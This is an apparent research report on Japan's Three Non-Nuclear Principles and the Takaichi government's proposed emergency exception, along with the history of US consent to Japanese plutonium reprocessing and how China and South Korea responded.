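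On 26 November 2025, Komeito's leader, Tetsuo Saito, who represents Hiroshima, urged Takaichi in a parliamentary debate to abandon any review of the principles. She replied that Japan was upholding them and that she had not explicitly ordered a review. Jiji Press pointed out in January that she did not say Japan would continue to uphold them.

Three weeks later, an official in the prime minister's office who reportedly worked on security policy told journalists, "I think we should possess nuclear weapons." The official added that Japan could rely only on itself, but admitted that getting the weapons would not be quick. The next day the chief government spokesman, Minoru Kihara, said that policy had not changed (Washington Times, 2025). He did not deny the remark or say whether the official would stay.

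The ruling parties made their proposals in June 2026. The LDP's proposal did not mention the principles, while the Japan Innovation Party's called for a "realistic review" of the ban on introducing nuclear weapons into Japan. A source in the Japan Innovation Party later told the Mainichi Shimbun that the prime minister's office had asked the party to "go a step further" than the LDP could. Xinhua, China's state news agency, relayed the story in *Japan PM's Office pressed JIP to go further in calling for review* (2026). If the source is right, Takaichi's office had encouraged a review that she had not formally ordered.

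Takaichi was more open in the Diet on 14 October. She said her government still upheld the principles but that there was "still room for discussion" about how the new documents would word them, according to Xinhua's *Takaichi may revise wording on Japan's three non-nuclear principles* (2026), which cited the Nikkei newspaper. She also said Okada's answer could be reconsidered. In early November Japanese news agencies reported that the plan was taking shape. According to Jiji Press' *Japan Mulls Allowing Nuclear Weapons Entry in Emergencies* (2026), the government would keep the principles but add an exception allowing nuclear weapons to enter Japan in an emergency, incorporating the substance of Okada's answer in some form.

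Later that month the Asahi Shimbun reported a second change, to the rules on arms exports. The preamble to those rules commits Japan to "observing the Three Non-Nuclear Principles" and to not becoming a military power that threatens other countries. The government was considering deleting both commitments, according to Xinhua's *Japanese gov't eyes removing reference to non-nuclear principles from arms export document* (2026).

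The expert panel's draft still calls on Japan to keep the "basic philosophy" of the principles, and the panel could hold its last meeting as early as 7 December, according to Jiji Press' *Japan Panel to Seek Comprehensive Decision on Nuclear-Powered Submarines* (2026). Ministers would probably adopt the documents in mid or late December. The exception was not yet assured of support even within the LDP, where several members urged caution at a meeting on 1 December, according to China News Service's *日本推动修订“安保三文件”引批评* (2026).

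### The argument over an exception

The government's case rests on deterrence. An American promise to defend Japan with nuclear weapons is less believable if Japan refuses to let those weapons near its ports in a war. Takaichi has made this argument for years, and the new cruise missile makes it more practical. Supporters can also say that the exception is sixteen years old, that Okada's party was not hawkish, and that every government since has inherited his answer. According to Nagasaki Culture Telecasting's *核「持ち込ませず」に例外明記案* (2026), a senior official asked how long Japan should go on citing "the Okada answer" instead of finding its own words.

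The government's reason for removing the principles from the arms export rules is weaker. A source told the Asahi that the preamble dated from the coalition with Komeito and no longer suited a government that wants to sell more arms. A former LDP minister answered that the reference had never hindered exports and that deleting it could do more harm than good at home and abroad, according to UA.News' *Japan considers removing reference to non-nuclear principles from arms transfer rules* (2026). The former minister's argument is persuasive, because the government has allowed exports of lethal weapons in principle since April 2026 with the preamble in place.

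Critics of the emergency exception object to how it is being introduced as well as to what it would allow. The disarmament campaigner Akira Kawasaki notes that the Diet passed its resolutions unanimously, and argues that one cabinet should not change the policy without a Diet debate. Kawasaki (2026), in *核兵器禁止条約への参加こそ、非核三原則を守る道*, adds that the session was due to end on 12 December, which left almost no time for a debate. From when Takaichi took office to the end of October 2026, the upper house accepted 286 statements from local assemblies asking the government to keep the principles or making similar demands. Tsuyoshi Yamakawa, a 90-year-old survivor of the Nagasaki bombing, warned that exceptions tend to grow stronger once they exist.

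Yamakawa's warning is more than a slippery-slope argument. Okada described what a government might be forced to do. A written exception in the national strategy would commit Japan more firmly, and officials would then need criteria for letting the weapons in and a procedure for deciding with Washington, as the Mainichi noted in a report summarised by the Russian magazine *Profil* (2026). This planning would make the exception easier to use. It would also make American help more credible, which is what the government wants.

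### What a revocable promise can tell an outsider

The Government of Japan told NPT members in its 2024 report, *Implementation of the action plan agreed at the 2010 Review Conference*, that it "continues to adhere to the basic policy" of observing the principles. This accurately describes present policy, but it cannot bind the next cabinet. Nor can anyone inspect compliance. The IAEA checks plutonium, but no international body checks whether visiting warships carry nuclear weapons, and the United States by custom neither confirms nor denies it.

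The promise can still be informative because a prime minister who openly renounced the bans on possessing and producing nuclear weapons would face opposition from atomic bomb survivors, local assemblies and much of the public. Few would accept that without a serious purpose, so foreign governments would have good reason to treat the announcement as a warning, and it might come before inspectors noticed anything.

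The promise gives no warning if a government breaks it in secret, as Japanese governments did by letting in American ships carrying nuclear weapons. But letting an ally's ship into port required little more than silence. To build a bomb in secret, Japan would have to divert plutonium that the IAEA monitors with cameras and seals, and keep many engineers quiet. The secret understandings are therefore good evidence against trusting the ban on introducing nuclear weapons, but weaker evidence that Japan could hide a weapons programme.

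Changing the promise sends a signal even if nothing else changes. Prime ministers had repeated for decades that they would uphold the principles, so Takaichi's omission of the phrase in November 2025 was more informative than another repetition would have been. Deleting the principles from the export rules would also mainly express an attitude, since the words have no practical effect on arms sales.

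A suspicious neighbour may see the signal as a first step towards lifting the bans on possession and production, and can cite the official who called for a Japanese bomb. But a government that makes room for American weapons may instead be trying to avoid needing its own. Kawasaki (2026) opposes Takaichi's policy but acknowledges in *非核三原則と原潜* that she has rejected both a Japanese arsenal and nuclear sharing, in which an ally helps to plan and deliver American weapons. The reported drafts fit this second reading better, because they concern only American weapons and keep the other two bans. The exception would not add to Japan's plutonium or shorten the time it would need to build a bomb.

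The 2022 strategy states that the policy of upholding all three principles will not change, and this sentence therefore deserves as much attention as the exception. If the cabinet keeps it and adds an emergency clause, the new strategy will largely put in writing what ministers have said since 2010. If the cabinet drops it, Japan will also have withdrawn a written assurance that it will not make its own nuclear weapons, which would give outsiders more reason to worry than a visit by a nuclear-armed submarine.

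## Did these measures satisfy the United States?

The United States came to accept Japan's plutonium programme, but American officials seldom gave inspection results as the reason. In 1977 President Jimmy Carter tried to keep Japan from starting its first reprocessing plant, then settled for a limit on how much fuel the plant could treat. In 1988 the United States replaced most of its case-by-case control with advance consent to thirty years of reprocessing. The officials who argued for these concessions wrote mainly about the damage refusal would do to the alliance. Their opponents in Washington seldom suspected Japan of wanting a bomb, and worried more about the example Japan would set and the plutonium it would accumulate.

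### A plant Washington had encouraged

American officials had urged Japan in the late 1960s to build the pilot plant at Tokai, according to the State Department's November 1980 briefing paper, *US Japanese Negotiations on the Tokai Mura Reprocessing Facility*. The United States also enriched most of Japan's reactor fuel, which gave it "consent rights", a supplier's legal right to approve what a customer does with the fuel. From 1972 the two countries' nuclear agreement required a joint decision before a new reprocessing plant could start, as Kitamura explains in *Japan's Plutonium Program* (1996).

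In 1974 India exploded a device made with plutonium from a research reactor, and the United States turned against the technology it had been promoting. President Carter's directive of March 1977 aimed to keep plutonium away from states without nuclear weapons, and indefinitely postponed commercial reprocessing in the United States. *Spent fuel good enough for bomb, U.S. told Japan in 1977* (The Japan Times, 2013) reports that in February 1977 an American arms control official told a Japanese diplomat it was wrong to think reactor-grade plutonium could not be used in weapons.

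By then Japan had spent 14 years and $170 million on Tokai, which was ready for its first trials that spring. Prime Minister Takeo Fukuda publicly called the plant a life-and-death issue. Mike Mansfield, the new American ambassador, warned Carter that stopping the plant would harm relations and persuaded him to drop his opposition, according to The Japan Times' *U.S. withdrew opposition to Tokai plant* (2003).

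### The settlement of September 1977

That summer a joint team examined fourteen ways of running Tokai. The United States preferred coprocessing, which leaves some uranium mixed with the plutonium so the plant never produces pure plutonium. The team found no method that would rule out diversion. Smith, Holbrooke and Nye (1977) then offered Carter three choices in *Options Paper to the President on the Japanese Nuclear Reprocessing Facility*. Gerard Smith was about to become Carter's chief non-proliferation negotiator, and Richard Holbrooke ran the State Department's East Asian bureau.

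| Choice | Highest estimates of extra cost to Japan | Officials' view |
|---|---|---|
| Run Tokai normally on a limited amount of fuel, as a test site for new inspection equipment | About $15 million | Japan might accept, but it offered no alternative to ordinary reprocessing |
| Start normally on a limited amount of fuel, then carry out a major coprocessing experiment | $241–380 million | Japan would probably accept if cost and delay were not excessive |
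| Allow only coprocessing, after altering the plant | $243–400 million | Closest to American policy, but Japan would most likely refuse |

Smith and colleagues openly acknowledged that the American legal position was weak, writing that American rights "relate exclusively to judging safeguards effectiveness at Tokai". Their main objection to reprocessing was that even technically perfect safeguards would not stop a government from ending or breaking its safeguards agreement. Washington was therefore using its right to judge safeguards to press a concern that better safeguards could not remove.

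Carter took the second choice. His instructions are in the State Department's *Telegram From the Department of State to Secretary of State Vance*. Japan had to let the IAEA inspect Tokai continuously, limit the plutonium it separated to what its advanced reactor research needed, and postpone any major step towards a second plant that would treat 1,500 tonnes of fuel a year. The negotiator could ask for tests of advanced safeguards equipment but was not to insist on them. Carter evidently cared more about delaying the second plant than about improving the safeguards equipment at Tokai.

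Japan's minister at the talks, Sosuke Uno, offered to delay building a plant that would have turned Tokai's plutonium solution into solid oxide. Japan had already spent $5 million on its design. In return, the Americans let Japan put off the decision on coprocessing for two years. Smith (1977), in *Significance of the Japanese Offer to Delay Construction*, told Washington that the offer was a very important concession. While the plutonium stayed in solution, it would be a step further from use in a weapon, and the United States could cite Japan's restraint to other countries that wanted to reprocess. He added that a late Japanese request for a guaranteed supply of plutonium from elsewhere made the offer somewhat less attractive.

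The two governments settled in September 1977 on these terms:

- Tokai could reprocess up to 99 tonnes of American-supplied fuel during an initial two years.
- Japan would store the plutonium for that period instead of making it into fuel.
- The IAEA could inspect the plant continuously, and Japan, the United States and France, which had supplied the plant, would use it to develop better safeguards.
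- Japan would make no major move towards the second plant while an international study of the fuel cycle was under way.
- Japan would say publicly that plutonium posed "a serious proliferation danger" and that using it in ordinary reactors was premature. The wording is in *Nuclear fuel cycle in Japan*, an article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists.

At the yield planned for Rokkasho today, 99 tonnes of spent fuel would produce about 100 significant quantities of plutonium. The fuel of the 1970s held somewhat less, but the 99-tonne limit still allowed Japan far more plutonium than a few bombs would need. The limit slowed the programme and made it easier for Carter to tell other countries that Tokai was an experiment.

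The study, called the International Nuclear Fuel Cycle Evaluation, ended in 1980 without finding a technical way to remove the risk from reprocessing. The two governments extended the Tokai settlement several times, and in January 1981, a week before Carter left office, they allowed another 50 tonnes. In exchange, Japan promised not to make any major move towards a new plant before 1 June, according to the State Department's *Tokai-Mura Negotiations Text of Notes* (1981).

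President Ronald Reagan ended the limits. The agreement of October 1981, printed in the United Nations Treaty Series' *Joint determination for reprocessing of special nuclear material of United States origin* (1981), let Tokai treat American fuel up to its design capacity of 210 tonnes a year. The United States praised Japan's "excellent record" of improving safeguards there, and Japan undertook to encourage designs that would make future plants easier to inspect. Japan also agreed to mix its plutonium with uranium when converting it to powder. This was much less than coprocessing, since the plant would still separate pure plutonium first, but Japanese plants have made mixed powder ever since.

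### Oplinger's warning

The U.S. Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act of 1978 made the remaining controls more visible. It required the president to renegotiate existing agreements and tightened the rules for approving reprocessing of American-supplied fuel. When a Japanese company wanted to send spent fuel to Britain or France, the Energy Department had to consult other agencies, including the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and give fifteen days' public notice. Congress could add to the delay. In September 1978 the administration put off a decision on a Tokyo Electric shipment to Britain after the chairman of a U.S. House committee wrote to Carter with his concerns, although the waiting period had already run out.

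Ambassador Mansfield thought this was a poor way to treat an ally. In a letter to Smith, the U.S. Embassy in Tokyo (1978) described the repeated requests as "rather embarrassing" for Japan. Mansfield warned against imposing stricter controls on Japan than on West Germany, and predicted "another major confrontation" if the United States refused to let Japan bring home plutonium separated for it in Europe.

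Smith then proposed to replace the individual decisions with approvals covering several years. His memorandum, *Nonproliferation Strategy for 1980 and Beyond* (Vance and Smith, 1980), which Secretary of State Cyrus Vance sent to Carter, puts Japan in the lowest-risk group of countries because it had joined the NPT, accepted full safeguards and otherwise posed no demonstrable danger. Smith also argued that the United States had no right to veto reprocessing in the European Community and "cannot politically treat Japan less favorably than Europe". He added that American policy would have little effect on these countries' ability to make weapons, because they already had the means to develop them.

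Gerald Oplinger, who handled the subject on the National Security Council staff, disagreed. Three plants were planned, in Japan, France and Britain. Oplinger (1980), in *PRC Option's Paper re Non-Proliferation*, calculated that any one of them "would more than swamp" the plutonium needs of all the world's breeder (fast reactor) programmes, and that together they would create a surplus of several hundred tonnes by 2000. The surplus would push countries into using plutonium in ordinary reactors just to get rid of it.

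He worried that other countries would follow the example of Japan and Europe, though he regarded neither as "a direct proliferation threat". He also feared that governments would want to recover their investment by exporting the technology. He thought Washington had more power than Smith admitted, since it controlled virtually all the fuel that the planned Japanese plant would treat. Strict use of Washington's consent rights would have made the plant commercially doubtful.

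Oplinger was right about the surplus, though he got the timing and some details wrong. He wrongly called the plutonium "weapons-grade", and the Japanese plant has still not opened. But Britain and France alone held about 255 tonnes of unused civilian plutonium at the end of 2024, and Japan, whose breeder programme failed, turned to burning MOX in ordinary reactors, as he had predicted.

Others in Washington and Tokyo shared his doubts. A State Department official had calculated in 1979 that Japan would have too much plutonium by 1990 even without the second plant, and a draft report by a Japanese government research institute concluded in 1980 that Japan did not need a second plant. A White House adviser called the draft "something of a bombshell". *Japan Announces Policy Change on Plutonium Overhang* (2018), from the National Security Archive at George Washington University, publishes and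 summarises these papers among a total of 36. Carter let Smith explore his proposals with the allies but wrote that he might not want to go forward with them, and Carter lost the election in November 1980.

### Thirty years of consent in advance

Reagan's negotiators had promised a long-term arrangement by the end of 1984, and reached one with Japan in 1987. Congress approved it the next year. The United States gave its consent in advance for thirty years, so Japan no longer had to ask each time it reprocessed American-supplied fuel or used the plutonium. The consent covered an agreed list of plants, and Japan could add to the list.

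Gary Milhollin, a law professor who ran a campaign group against the spread of nuclear weapons, argued against the agreement before the House Committee on Foreign Affairs. Milhollin (1988), in *Proposed Nuclear Trade Agreement with Japan*, estimated that more than 80 per cent of Japan's plutonium was under American control, and that the share would not fall below 75 per cent before the twenty-first century. The consent rights covered this plutonium because it came from uranium that the United States had enriched. Japan expected to get more of its enrichment at home and from other countries, so the share has probably fallen since. The yearly plutonium balance doesn't help to measure the share, because it leaves out which supplier's conditions apply.

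Under the new agreement Japan still had to keep American-supplied material under safeguards and in peaceful use. The United States could suspend its advance consent in an exceptional case that threatened its national security or significantly raised the risk of proliferation. The agreement gave breaking or leaving the NPT as examples. It also set stricter rules for flying plutonium between countries. Milhollin dismissed the suspension right because international law would have allowed the same response anyway. He pointed out that Washington could previously withhold its approval before anything went wrong, without anyone being able to call that a breach, but would now have to show that something grave had happened.

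He also attacked the procedure for adding plants. Japan would send a note stating that a new plant followed an agreed safeguards concept, and the United States could reply only that it had received the note. Caspar Weinberger, the former defence secretary, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission also opposed the agreement. The commission doubted that an exchange of notes was enough, and feared that 200 to 300 kg of plutonium a year could go unaccounted for. That is close to 263 kg, the smallest loss that annual accounting at Rokkasho would reliably detect.

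Some of Milhollin's arguments were weaker. He told the committee that the United States would have no right to act if Japan changed its nuclear policy or left the alliance, and could demand the plutonium back only after a diversion. But by his own account, the agreement let Washington suspend consent if Japan left the NPT, which could happen before any diversion. He also expected Japan to extract about 40 tonnes of plutonium by 1995, but according to Kitamura, its stock at the end of 1994 was 13.1 tonnes. The surplus therefore grew much more slowly than he feared.

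His testimony also shows that Washington had granted every Japanese request to use plutonium under the consent right it was giving up. In the early 1980s it had held up one shipment of about 250 kg from France until Japan, the United States and France provided warships to escort it. The United States had therefore used the right mainly to improve the conditions under which Japan used and shipped plutonium. Congress would also lose the regular reports that came with the right.

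The administration's internal papers on the negotiations were still classified when the National Security Archive wrote about them in 2018. The administration argued publicly that the agreement would make nuclear trade "more stable and predictable". Milhollin agreed that it would do so for Japan.

### The research plutonium and the 2018 deadline

American policy hardened a little after the Cold War. In 1993 the Clinton administration said it would keep its commitments to Japan and western Europe on civilian plutonium programmes but discourage such programmes elsewhere, and it later ended cooperation with Japan on reprocessing and breeder technology. It did not try to withdraw the consent given in 1988.

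Barack Obama's administration asked Japan to give up some of the material itself. The Fast Critical Assembly at Tokai, a facility for testing the physics of fast reactors, held plutonium and highly enriched uranium, much of it better suited to weapons than the plutonium from power stations. Japan agreed to give it up at the Hague nuclear security summit in March 2014, and finished shipping it to the United States in 2016. The plutonium came to 331 kg, or 41 significant quantities, which was less than 1 per cent of Japan's total stock.

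Washington's main worry in this case was theft. Nautilus Institute's *Deficiency of Nuclear Security* describes American concern about security at this facility and Rokkasho, and calls that concern a key motive for Obama's request. A clean safeguards record could not settle the matter, because IAEA inspectors can report that no plutonium is missing from a building, but guarding the building is the state's job.

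The 1988 agreement's initial thirty-year term was due to end in July 2018, which gave critics in Washington a deadline. Non-proliferation specialists among them, including the director of NPEC, a Washington policy centre, signed a joint statement about Japan's 48 tonnes of plutonium and its plan to separate up to 8 tonnes more a year. They reminded Japan that at The Hague it had endorsed the aim of minimising nuclear material. Robert Gallucci, who had drafted a critique of Smith's proposals in 1980, was still warning about civilian plutonium in 2017. That June the National Security Archive published the Carter papers, including Oplinger's memorandum, and the Japanese press covered them widely.

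Neither government gave notice to end the agreement, so it continued automatically on 17 July 2018. Two weeks later the Japan Atomic Energy Commission promised to reduce the plutonium stock. Reuters reported that American and Chinese pressure had influenced the decision, while other accounts credited Japan's foreign minister, Taro Kono. The National Security Archive thought American pressure plausible because Donald Trump's administration had kept Obama's more critical view of reprocessing. This evidence is weaker than the 1977 cables, and it does not show that Washington ever threatened to end the agreement.

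Since the extension, either government can end the agreement with six months' notice, and the United States would not have to prove that Japan had done anything wrong. This is a stronger threat than the right to suspend consent, though carrying it out would disrupt nuclear trade for both countries.

### What moved Washington

The timing of the transparency measures limits how much credit they deserve for satisfying the United States. Japan's full-scope safeguards agreement came into force in December 1977, almost three months after the Tokai settlement. The plutonium balances and the Additional Protocol came in the 1990s, too late to influence the 1988 consent. By 2018 the balances were partly hurting Japan's case, because critics used its published total to argue that it had too much plutonium.

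Inspection mattered, but it was evidently not enough on its own to earn American consent. A country outside the NPT, or without full safeguards, could not have joined Smith's lowest-risk group, and the joint work on instruments at Tokai gave the two governments something to cite when they lifted the limits in 1981. South Korea had also joined the NPT and accepted full safeguards, yet the United States discouraged it from using plutonium. Milhollin attributed this to South Korea's "nuclear weapon ambitions" and its volatile region.

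Washington's legal control over the fuel achieved more. It limited Tokai's output for four years and delayed the second plant. It is also why Japan made mixed powder and why warships escorted a shipment. It could have achieved still more if Carter or his successors had been willing to refuse Japan outright, but they were not, and the reason recorded in the documents is nearly always the alliance. Holbrooke wrote in 1980 that continued resistance could "open a fissure in our relationship", and Mansfield had said much the same since 1977.

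Oplinger challenged this reasoning too. He saw little evidence that allied governments, as distinct from their nuclear bureaucracies, thought the matter urgent. Later in 1980, the embassy in Tokyo gave his view some support by reporting that Japan would limit its criticism because it depended on American enrichment and reactor parts. He was probably wrong about 1977, since Fukuda had raised Tokai with Carter twice and staked his public position on it. But by 1980 Tokai was running, and the dispute was about a future plant that a Japanese institute thought unnecessary. A longer delay might therefore have done Washington less harm than Smith and Holbrooke feared.

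The alliance also gave American officials a reason to expect restraint from Japan. Studies by the State Department and the arms control agency in 1964 and 1965 had concluded that Japan could become a major nuclear power within six years, and that whether it did so would depend on its confidence in American protection. They recommended a credible deterrent and close technical cooperation, including on civilian nuclear power. A 1974 intelligence estimate found that Japan was keeping open the option of building a weapon. The CIA and the State Department's analysts thought Japan was highly unlikely to build one unless American guarantees collapsed and a serious threat emerged. On that view, American confidence in Japan depended mostly on commitments that Washington controlled, and inspectors at Tokai could neither strengthen nor check those commitments.

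## Did they calm China, South Korea and other neighbours?

Japan's safeguards and transparency have only partly calmed its neighbours. They have no alliance with Japan and no consent rights over its nuclear fuel, so they have had to judge its plutonium programme mostly from what Japan and the IAEA publish. China was already warning about the stockpile in the 1990s, and in 2026 it asked NPT members to act against what it called Japan's pursuit of nuclear weapons. Some South Korean experts have also feared the stockpile, but South Korea's more lasting complaint is that Japan is allowed to do things that South Korea is not. As far as outsiders know, no neighbour has started a weapons programme because of Japan's plutonium.

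### What would count as fear

Official protests are the easiest evidence of fear to find but also the weakest, because governments can protest with little effort and for many reasons. A military or nuclear response would be much stronger evidence, since governments rarely spend billions on a fear they do not have, but the obvious candidates have better explanations. China tested its first nuclear device thirteen years before Japan began reprocessing, and South Korea arms itself mainly against North Korea.

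A demand for equal rights is harder to interpret. A government that feared a Japanese reprocessing plant would want Japan not to run it, but one that wanted its own plant would find Japan's a useful precedent. Polls measure public opinion, which may differ from what officials think. Green and Furukawa wrote in 2000 that polls showed Japan's neighbours did not completely believe its non-nuclear promises, because of its plutonium recycling and its rockets. This is weak evidence, because they name no poll and give no figures.

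Some complaints are sincere and others are made for advantage. A complaint is more likely to be sincere if the government also makes it when relations are good, and if the remedy it proposes would reduce the danger it describes. Neither sign is conclusive, because a frightened government may wait until others are ready to listen, and a cynical one can pick a sensible demand. Many governments probably have both motives, since a real worry about a rival is also useful to publicise.

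The worry in China and the Koreas has historical causes that have little to do with plutonium and that inspectors cannot address. Many Japanese feel that their country has a special moral standing on nuclear weapons as the only victim of a nuclear attack. Green and Furukawa observe that this counts for less in China and the Koreas than what those countries suffered under Japanese rule, and that Japanese officials are often surprised by how much suspicion they meet. They also note that Prime Minister Sato told President Lyndon Johnson in 1965 that Japan should acquire nuclear weapons if China had them.

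### The shipment of 1992–93

The first big test of foreign opinion came in 1984, when Japan shipped home 253 kg of plutonium that a French plant had separated from Japanese spent fuel. The shipment caused a dispute in the US Congress, while few people had noticed thirteen shipments of 25 to 100 kg from Britain in the 1970s. Japan and the United States then planned to fly later loads, but Senator Frank Murkowski objected to a refuelling stop in his state, Alaska, and persuaded Congress to set much stricter tests for the containers. The two governments went back to ships.

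The Japanese ship *Akatsuki Maru* left France in November 1992 with far more plutonium than any earlier shipment, and reached Japan in January 1993. *International Responses to Japanese Plutonium Programs* (Skolnikoff, Suzuki and Oye, 1995) gives the cargo as 1.7 tonnes in the text and 1.5 tonnes in a table. The larger figure is probably the weight of the plutonium oxide powder, and the smaller one the weight of the plutonium in it, which makes up 88 per cent of the oxide. The 1.5 tonnes of plutonium is nearly 190 significant quantities. Planners expected about thirty such voyages over the following decade.

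Kitamura wrote that the voyage provoked "intense international controversy". Indonesia, Malaysia and Singapore were among the coastal states that wanted the ship to keep out of the Strait of Malacca. The New York Times argued in an editorial that Japan was needlessly raising the risk that nuclear weapons would spread (Katahara 1997, *Japan's Plutonium Policy*). Members of the US Congress tried to restrict plutonium ships' access to American ports. Japan kept the route secret because the international convention on protecting nuclear material limits what governments may publish about transport, and the secrecy made people more anxious.

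The security was good. An armed Japanese coastguard vessel escorted the ship, and in June 1993 the General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, reported that American officials were satisfied with the precautions. That September, the US Department of Energy concluded that the containers were adequate and that an accident would pose very little risk to people or the environment. Both findings came after the voyage, but publishing them earlier would not have answered all the critics, because they covered the risks of theft and accidents, not why Japan needs tonnes of plutonium.

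Japan had already faced that question in France. French export law required Japan to show that it needed the plutonium, but Japanese officials had assumed that the thirty-year American consent would be enough. The two governments argued over it.

The controversy pushed Japan towards greater openness. In July 1993 a Japanese government council proposed an international register of plutonium and highly enriched uranium, and nine-country talks on plutonium guidelines began the next year. In its 1994 programme, the Japan Atomic Energy Commission acknowledged that anxiety abroad had followed the shipment, and made it regular policy to publish plutonium stocks. Japan therefore publishes its yearly plutonium balance partly because of foreign protest, although much of that protest came from the United States and environmental groups, and it was largely about safety and theft.

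### Why keeping the rules did not end the worry

Skolnikoff and his two co-authors, all at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), set out to explain why foreign concern persisted although Japan was carefully meeting its formal obligations. One of them, Suzuki, later became vice-chairman of the Japan Atomic Energy Commission, and he and Takubo criticised its 2018 plutonium policy.

The study has two weaknesses. Japan's Power Reactor and Nuclear Fuel Development Corporation, which ran the Tokai plants, paid for part of it, and none of the 34 organisations it lists as consulted is from China, Korea or South-East Asia. Sixteen are in Japan, and the rest are British, French, American or international. Its account of Asian opinion therefore comes from articles, conference papers and news reports. The study is good evidence of how Western specialists saw the programme and what Japanese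 insiders said about it, but weaker evidence of what worried Beijing or Seoul.

The authors thought the most important concern was the "demonstration effect": other countries would cite Japan's programme to justify their own and might guard their plutonium less carefully. A state that follows every rule can still set a precedent, and its clean record may make that precedent more attractive. Japan's large commitment to plutonium also made it awkward for the country to oppose such programmes elsewhere.

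Another concern was that Japan's stated reasons did not seem to justify the cost. Japan argued that uranium would run short, but known reserves had doubled between 1967 and 1981, and by 1993 the price had fallen by more than half in real terms. A 1994 study by the Nuclear Energy Agency, an intergovernmental body, estimated that disposing of spent fuel directly cost 140 to 640 ECU per kilogram (the ECU was the forerunner of the euro), while reprocessing it and turning the waste into glass cost 630 to 1,300 ECU. When outsiders find a government's reasons for heavy spending unconvincing, they start to look for a hidden one, and the obvious hidden reason to produce plutonium is to build a bomb.

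Skolnikoff and colleagues found no evidence that Japan had designed its programme to help it build weapons. They pointed out that a huge commercial plant would be unnecessary for that purpose, because the small plant at Tokai could already separate about 450 kg of fissile plutonium a year. They offered a "benign, though unflattering" explanation instead:

- Power companies had to name a disposal method for spent fuel before they could build a reactor, and local communities wanted the fuel taken away. Reprocessing was the official answer to both demands.
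- Rokkasho's village and prefecture relied on the money, and might refuse to store waste if the reprocessing plant went elsewhere.
- Almost all of Japan's big industrial groups had a share in a project that would cost more than two trillion yen.
- Officials were reluctant to reverse a policy that several ministries and most power companies had helped to write.
- Many engineers and officials thought it was wrong to waste the energy left in spent fuel.

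The authors admit that they did not investigate these factors in detail. The corporation that ran the programme funded their work and would naturally prefer a benign explanation, which is another reason for caution. But they advised Japan to scale the programme down, which a plutonium producer is unlikely to have wanted.

Japan's promise to hold no surplus plutonium reassured outsiders less than it might have. Ordinary reactors can burn plutonium but do not need it, so planners could match demand to supply by changing the number of reactors due to use MOX fuel. The plans balanced on paper while Japan's stock of separated plutonium grew from 6.4 tonnes at the end of 1992 to 10.8 tonnes a year later and, according to Katahara, 16.1 tonnes at the end of 1995. Because Japan published the figures, its neighbours could see the stock growing right after it made the promise.

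Japan's government made matters worse by contradicting itself. In June 1994 Prime Minister Tsutomu Hata said Japan certainly had the capability to possess nuclear weapons but had not made them. The Foreign Ministry then said Japan did not have the capability, because it had no expertise or experience in producing them. The year before, Prime Minister Kiichi Miyazawa had resisted a G7 statement in favour of making the NPT permanent. Green and Furukawa think he mainly wanted to keep diplomatic leverage over North Korea and the nuclear powers, but many foreigners took it as a hint that Japan was keeping open the option of building nuclear weapons.

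### What the MIT authors recommended

The paper made seven recommendations. Japan should seriously consider alternatives to recycling, such as uranium mines and storage for spent fuel, and concentrate on long-term research. It should slow, shrink or suspend commercial plutonium use, so that plants separated only as much plutonium as reactors needed. It should open its policy-making to public debate and independent analysis, and invite other countries to take part in its nuclear work and help explore international control of plutonium stocks. It should support non-proliferation vigorously, even if this meant opposing plutonium programmes elsewhere, and not encourage such programmes abroad.

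Only the advice on open policy-making and foreign participation is mainly about transparency. The stated aim was mainly to change the programme itself rather than its presentation. Japan did more to change the presentation. It published its balances and accepted the Additional Protocol, but it went on building Rokkasho and did not promise to reduce the stock until 2018.

Japan also never gave its neighbours a role in inspections. In the 1990s several former Japanese officials and American specialists proposed an Asian or Pacific version of Euratom, the European Union's nuclear agency, whose inspectors check plants throughout its member states. One proposal included shared plants for enrichment and reprocessing, with regional inspections to supplement the IAEA's. Katahara reported in 1997 that Tokyo was undecided, and no such body was set up. It would have faced serious obstacles, since China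 had nuclear weapons and North Korea was trying to get them. But Seoul could have learned more directly what was at Tokai from a South Korean inspector there than from any published table.

### South Korea's claim to equal treatment

In December 1991 South Korea and North Korea agreed in a joint declaration that neither would have plants for reprocessing or uranium enrichment, both of which Japan has kept. North Korea broke the agreement, and critics in the South soon began to ask why their country should observe it when Japan could reprocess and enrich with American approval.

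Skolnikoff and colleagues collected several examples of South Koreans arguing for reprocessing. In 1992 Chung-Taek Park, an official at the science ministry, listed it among the technologies his country needed and complained about the "technological hegemony of the advanced countries". Kim Taewoo of the Korea Institute for Defense Analyses, a state think tank, wrote in 1993 that enrichment and reprocessing were intrinsically peaceful, and contrasted American policy towards Korea with the thirty-year consent for Japan. The chairman of the National Assembly's foreign affairs committee wanted to review the 1991 declaration and argued that reprocessing would make nuclear power cheaper. Korean officials told the American journalist Selig Harrison that a unified Korea would insist on reprocessing "on the same terms as Japan".

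South Korea's argument extended Smith's 1980 case for treating Japan no less favourably than Europe. Washington could answer that South Korea had tried to get a weapons capability in the 1970s, and after 2004 it could also point to South Korea's undeclared enrichment and plutonium experiments. A South Korean could reply that Japan's record had gaps too, though the shortfalls at Tokai were accounting problems and nobody showed that Japan had hidden any experiments.

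Kim's writing shows how hard it is to tell South Korean fear of Japan's plutonium from a wish for the same advantage. He called Japan's policy an "asymptotic strategy", by which a country gets every part of a nuclear capability except the warheads, without having or revealing any military intention. He also said that Japan's potential was drawing the attention of South Korean intellectuals, if not of decision makers. So the same author presented Japan's plutonium both as a threat to Korea and as a privilege that Korea should share. Skolnikoff and colleagues reported that the South Korean government had expressed no official concern, which suggests that the wish for equal rights mattered more than fear.

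South Korea also had its own reasons to want reprocessing. It had nine power reactors in 1994 and expected its spent fuel to grow from 910 tonnes in 1990 to 7,000 tonnes by 2010, while local opposition was blocking new storage sites. The same pressures had driven Japan to reprocess. Japan's example gave South Korea a good argument, but the motive probably came from its own nuclear industry and, for those who wanted a weapons option, from the threat from North Korea.

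For decades the argument achieved little. The 2015 nuclear agreement between the United States and South Korea let the two governments discuss enrichment to below 20 per cent and allowed some research on treating spent fuel, but it fell far short of Japan's general consent. The American position then changed. In a joint fact sheet published in November 2025, after talks between Presidents Donald Trump and Lee Jae-myung, the United States said it supported "the process that will lead to" civil enrichment and reprocessing in South Korea. This support was subject to the existing agreement and American law, and the United States set no date.

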